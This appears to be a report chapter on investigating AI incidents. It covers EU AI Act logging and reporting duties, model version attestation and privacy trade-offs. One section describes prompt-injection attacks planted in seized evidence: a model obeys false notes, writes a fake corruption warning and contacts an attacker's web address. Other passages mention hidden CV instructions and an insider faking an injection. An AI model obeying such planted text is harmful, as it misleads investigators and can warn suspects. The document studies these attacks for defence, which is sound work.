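The logs in the Times lawsuit exist because OpenAI kept them for its own purposes and a court later ordered it to keep more. The European Union's AI Act requires companies to keep certain records before anything goes wrong, but only for systems it classifies as high-risk. These include systems for the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and AI in products covered by the safety laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices.

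### What the AI Act requires

The Act distinguishes a system's provider, which develops it and puts it on the market, from its deployer, which uses it.

| Article | Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | The system must be able to log events automatically throughout its lifetime | 2 December 2027 (Annex III) or 2 August 2028 (Annex I) |
| 19 | The provider must keep the logs it controls for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise | The same dates |
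| 26 | The deployer must also keep logs for at least six months, and must report a serious incident to the provider first and then to the authorities | The same dates |
| 73 | The provider must report serious incidents and investigate them; the deployer takes over if it cannot reach the provider | 2 August 2026 |

In July 2026, an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed the rules for high-risk systems, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The reporting duty in Article 73 kept its original date, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*. But that duty covers only high-risk systems, and the amended timetable in *Article 113* also postpones the rules that define them. On a plain reading, providers have had a duty to report since August 2026 but may have nothing to report on until December 2027.

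A provider must report an incident as soon as it establishes a causal link with its system, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 73* page, sets a limit of 15 days after the provider becomes aware of the incident, or 10 days if somebody has died. The limit is two days for a widespread infringement of EU law or, according to the law firm Freshfields, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The first report may be incomplete.

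The provider does not have to decide by then whether anyone manipulated the system. The European Commission's draft guidance (2025) repeats the Act's definition of a serious incident, which covers "an incident or malfunctioning" that leads to certain kinds of harm and does not mention intent. Leaving intent out is sensible because early explanations are often wrong, as Hugging Face's first guess about its attackers was.

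The Commission was supposed to issue its guidance by August 2025 but published only a draft that September. The final version had not appeared by early September 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

After reporting, the provider must investigate without delay. It must inform the authorities before investigating in a way that alters the system and could affect a later evaluation of the causes. For example, an engineer who suspects poisoned data might retrain a model without it and overwrite the only copy of the original model. The rule does not require the provider to wait for the authorities' permission.

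The rule also covers only investigations, so a company could argue that it does not apply to an emergency repair. Microsoft advises responders to block known harmful inputs, apply filters and restrict access within the first hour. This is good advice for limiting harm, but a new filter can change the result of a later replay. Responders should therefore copy the evidence first, as the Coalition for Secure AI recommends, if they can do so without prolonging the harm.

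### Whether the required logs would be enough

Suppose a company uses a language model to rank job applicants, and one applicant hides an instruction in white text on a CV. The log contains the time, the applicant's number and the score. An investigator may be able to find the right application from these entries, but replaying the decision also requires the full context window, including the system prompt and any retrieved text, as well as the model version and its settings. Even if the company kept the CV, a newer text-extraction program might drop the hidden line.

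artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* reproduces the logging rule, which does not mention the context window, retrieved text or model version. It requires a system to be able to record events relevant to three purposes: identifying risks and substantial modifications, monitoring the system after its release, and monitoring its operation by the deployer. An investigator could argue that a hidden instruction is relevant to identifying a risk. But a provider could reasonably read the same words and log only the scores.

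The Act gives a minimum list of log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as a system that searches for faces in a crowd. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input data that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. If someone wears make-up designed to defeat the system and the system finds no match, the list does not require it to keep the picture, so the minimum log could omit the evidence of a successful attack.

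Some engineers and researchers read Article 12 more broadly. aai-institute's *Record-Keeping*, a guide for engineers, connects it with logs of individual outputs, dataset versions and enough records to reconstruct how a company produced a model. Such records would help an investigator trace poisoned data. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logging inputs, outputs, tool calls and model versions is not enough when people and AI share the work, because many failures come from unclear roles or poor oversight. In the recruitment case, the log should also help show whether a recruiter checked the ranking or simply accepted it. These are interpretations, so a company that logs less may not be breaking the law.

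Six months of logs would easily have covered the Cline attack, but might not be enough for a poisoned model that first misbehaves a year after training. The Act probably would not have applied to Cline's agent, because sorting bug reports is not an obvious high-risk use.

### Linking an output to the model that produced it

A log that gives only a model's name may not identify the system that produced an output, because a provider can update the model without changing its name. Dehghantanha and Homayoun therefore call for model version attestation, a verifiable, timestamped link between a behaviour and the model version, configuration, retrieved material and serving conditions behind it. They write that the AI Act points towards the need for such a link but does not define one.

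In a simple version, the provider would create a digitally signed record of each response and give the customer a copy. The record would contain the time, the sampling settings, the server software version, and hashes of the weights, the context window and the output. If the provider later claimed that a different version had produced the output, the signed copy would contradict that claim.

The signature would prove what the provider stated at the time, but a dishonest provider could sign the hash of one model and run another. An honest provider could also leave out something important. During Anthropic's faults in 2025, for example, a record of the weights alone would not have distinguished the faulty servers from the others.

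An investigator can easily reach the wrong conclusion when a provider updates a model without saying so. Suppose an assistant would have obeyed a planted instruction in 70% of runs on the day of the incident. The provider then trains the model to resist such instructions. A month later, the investigator runs the recorded input 20 times with the instruction and 20 times without it, and the harmful action never occurs. The instruction looks harmless because the investigator tested a different model from the one involved in the incident. An update could also cause the opposite mistake if the new model obeys an instruction that the old one ignored.

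Attestation would reveal the mismatch and identify the version to test, but the investigator could not test it if the provider had retired the model and deleted its weights. The provider therefore also needs to preserve the weights and enough of the serving software to run them.

As a simple precaution, a company that rents a model can run a fixed set of test prompts every day and save the answers. If the answers change sharply between the incident and the replay, the investigator should not rely on the replay. Unchanged answers are less informative, because an update might affect only how the model treats hidden instructions. The company may also be unable to stop the updates. It may be the provider of the recruitment tool under the AI Act and have to leave the tool unaltered while a separate supplier keeps changing the underlying model.

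### The case for keeping less

Keeping better records means storing more private text. Microsoft's responders write that minimal logging, restricted retention and anonymised inputs "narrow the forensic record" when a team needs to know what a user saw, what data the model accessed or how an attacker manipulated it. They recommend deciding how to reconcile privacy with the needs of an investigation before an incident, because the decision is no easier during one.

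Services have good reasons to keep logs only briefly. A context window may contain medical questions, private emails or a customer's files. A service that handles a million conversations a day will hold 30 million if it keeps them for 30 days, or about 180 million if it keeps them for six months. An intruder who copies the log gets them all, even though almost none would help an investigation. Employees can also misuse stored conversations, and courts can demand them. The preservation order against OpenAI covered chats that users had chosen to delete.

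EU law also limits what a company can keep for a possible investigation. The six-month minimum in Article 19 applies unless data protection law provides otherwise. Data protection law also continues to apply to personal data processed under the Act, according to a separate provision in Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the amended Act (2026). Data protection law generally requires companies to delete personal data they no longer need.

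A company can resolve some of the conflict by setting different retention periods for different records. Model versions, server settings, tool names and document hashes usually reveal much less about a user than the conversation does, so a company can often justify keeping them longer. If it deletes a supplier's document but keeps the hash, an investigator can later check whether the supplier's copy is identical to the deleted one.

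A company can keep the text itself for a short period and suspend deletion when somebody complains or an alarm goes off. This works well for harm that people notice quickly, such as a chatbot's strange political answers, but helps little with a data leak that the company discovers months later.

Anonymising the text can remove the evidence. If an injected instruction tells an assistant to send a contract to a particular email address, that address may be the best lead to the attacker, but redaction software is likely to delete it. A company could instead keep the original encrypted and require both an investigator and a privacy officer to approve access. This reduces casual misuse but creates another copy to protect.

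### Evidence planted for an AI to read

A record can survive intact and still mislead, because a suspect may have written it for the investigator to find. Forensic specialists use the term anti-forensics for attempts to make evidence unavailable or less useful. *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence* (Breitinger, Gruber and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when the investigator uses a language model to read the contents of a seized computer. Much of what the model reads comes from the suspect, who may have expected such a search.

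An attack can be described by its objective, its technique, where the suspect puts the material and how they conceal it. Of the five techniques, only injection is new with language models.

| Technique | Example |
|---|---|
| Destruction | Wiping a disk before the police seize it |
| Hiding | Saving text as a picture, so that a text-only model never receives it |
| Obstruction | Supplying more text than fits in the model's context window |
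| Modification | Changing a photograph's recorded location to create a false alibi |
| Injection | Planting an instruction that the model obeys |

The same text can affect a human examiner and a model differently. If a file contains the sentence "this file has been verified irrelevant", a human examiner will see a claim to check, but a model may treat it as an order to skip the file. A model also receives white text on a white page, which an examiner who looks only at the displayed page won't see. Breitinger and colleagues call this difference a perception gap. Human review gives little protection when the examiner sees only the model's summary.

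The researchers demonstrated three attacks that used plain, unhidden text on disk images, which are exact copies of a disk's contents. They connected Gemma 4 12B, a small open model, to the forensic program Autopsy and asked the model to examine the evidence.

In the first demonstration, the disk contained two photographs of rhinoceroses and a note that called the animals triceratopses. The note was made to look like the output of an automated picture classifier. When the researchers asked whether any pictures were classified as rhinos, the model answered no and cited the note. It could not check the photographs because its connection to Autopsy returned every file as text. After the researchers gave it a tool for viewing images, the same model pointed out that the note contradicted the photographs.

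The second note contained instructions for the model to record that the disk image was badly corrupted. The suspect could not know where the examiner's software could save files, so the note also included an instruction to find out. The model searched the available folders and wrote the false warning to the examiner's computer. A defence lawyer could use such a file to challenge the whole examination.

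According to the note in the third demonstration, the examiner had to register the case by contacting a web address. The possibility of an attack appeared in the model's reasoning, but the model contacted the address anyway. In a real case, contacting the address could warn the suspect that somebody was examining the device.

These are proofs of concept and do not show how often such attacks would work. Each reported demonstration was a single run on a local model, and the researchers tested no commercial forensic product. In wider tests, the model often failed to find the note, and larger models followed it less often. The examiner also had to grant permission to write files or use the network for the second and third attacks to work. The software asked for approval before each action by default, but the examiner could turn off these prompts with one click. Breitinger and colleagues also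 cite a study in which comments claiming that code had already passed an audit did not significantly change the verdicts of eight code-reviewing models.

Disconnecting the computer from the network would stop the third attack, and restricting where the model can write would limit the second. Neither measure would stop the model from relying on the note about the photographs. An investigator can test whether the model relied on a file by removing it and asking the question again. If the answer changes, the investigator should read the file and check its claim against other evidence, such as the photographs.

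Security logs, like seized computers, can carry injected text to the AI agents that read them, because outsiders control some of what the logs record. A model that reads other agents' transcripts, as GPT-5.6 Sol did in the Hugging Face investigation, could face the same risk, because text written to mislead an agent could also mislead the model reading its transcript.

Planted text can mislead investigators as well as AI systems. An employee who has secretly changed a system prompt could add an obvious injection to a supplier's document so that the harm looks like an outside attack. Replaying the incident without the document would reveal the trick, because the harmful behaviour would continue. But this test works only with the system prompt from the day of the incident. If the employee has since restored the old prompt and the investigator uses that one, the harmful behaviour will not appear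 with or without the document.

### How a report should describe the gaps

An investigator may find that a record is absent, has been altered, or is complete and genuine but never captured the deciding fact. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 487 public disclosures about AI agents and marks a detail as missing when the source does not establish it. It classes EchoLeak, the Copilot vulnerability, as a demonstration because no source documented harm to a customer. An incident report should likewise not state that no harm occurred just because there is no record of it.

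The table gives possible wording for an invented case in which an assistant emailed a contract to a stranger.

| Problem | Wording for the report |
|---|---|
| Absent record | "The operator deleted the context window after 30 days, under its normal schedule. We cannot say whether it contained an injected instruction." |
| Altered record | "The supplier's document does not match the hash logged on the day of the incident. A backup does match, and we used it. We do not know who changed the document or why." |
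| Fact never captured | "The email log is complete, but the software records only the recipient and time. It cannot show what caused the assistant to send the message." |

When a record is missing, the investigator should report where they looked and, if known, why it is missing. If it was deleted routinely, its absence is not evidence of what caused the incident. But if one conversation disappeared after three days while every other conversation from that week survived, the deletion needs investigating. The user may have deleted it, so the investigator should not call this a cover-up without evidence of who deleted it and why.

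Some records from a system can still be useful after another has been altered. In the Cline case, GH Archive had kept the original issue title, which the attacker later rewrote. Investigators should report which facts are supported by a copy that the suspect could not edit, and which depend only on the altered system. If nobody can recover the original, they should also state what the alteration could have hidden.

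A matching hash can give false confidence when the log never recorded the deciding fact. For example, in the Beijing case of the engineer who deleted AI data, a report based only on an authentic login record should have said that the account still worked, not that the engineer had permission.
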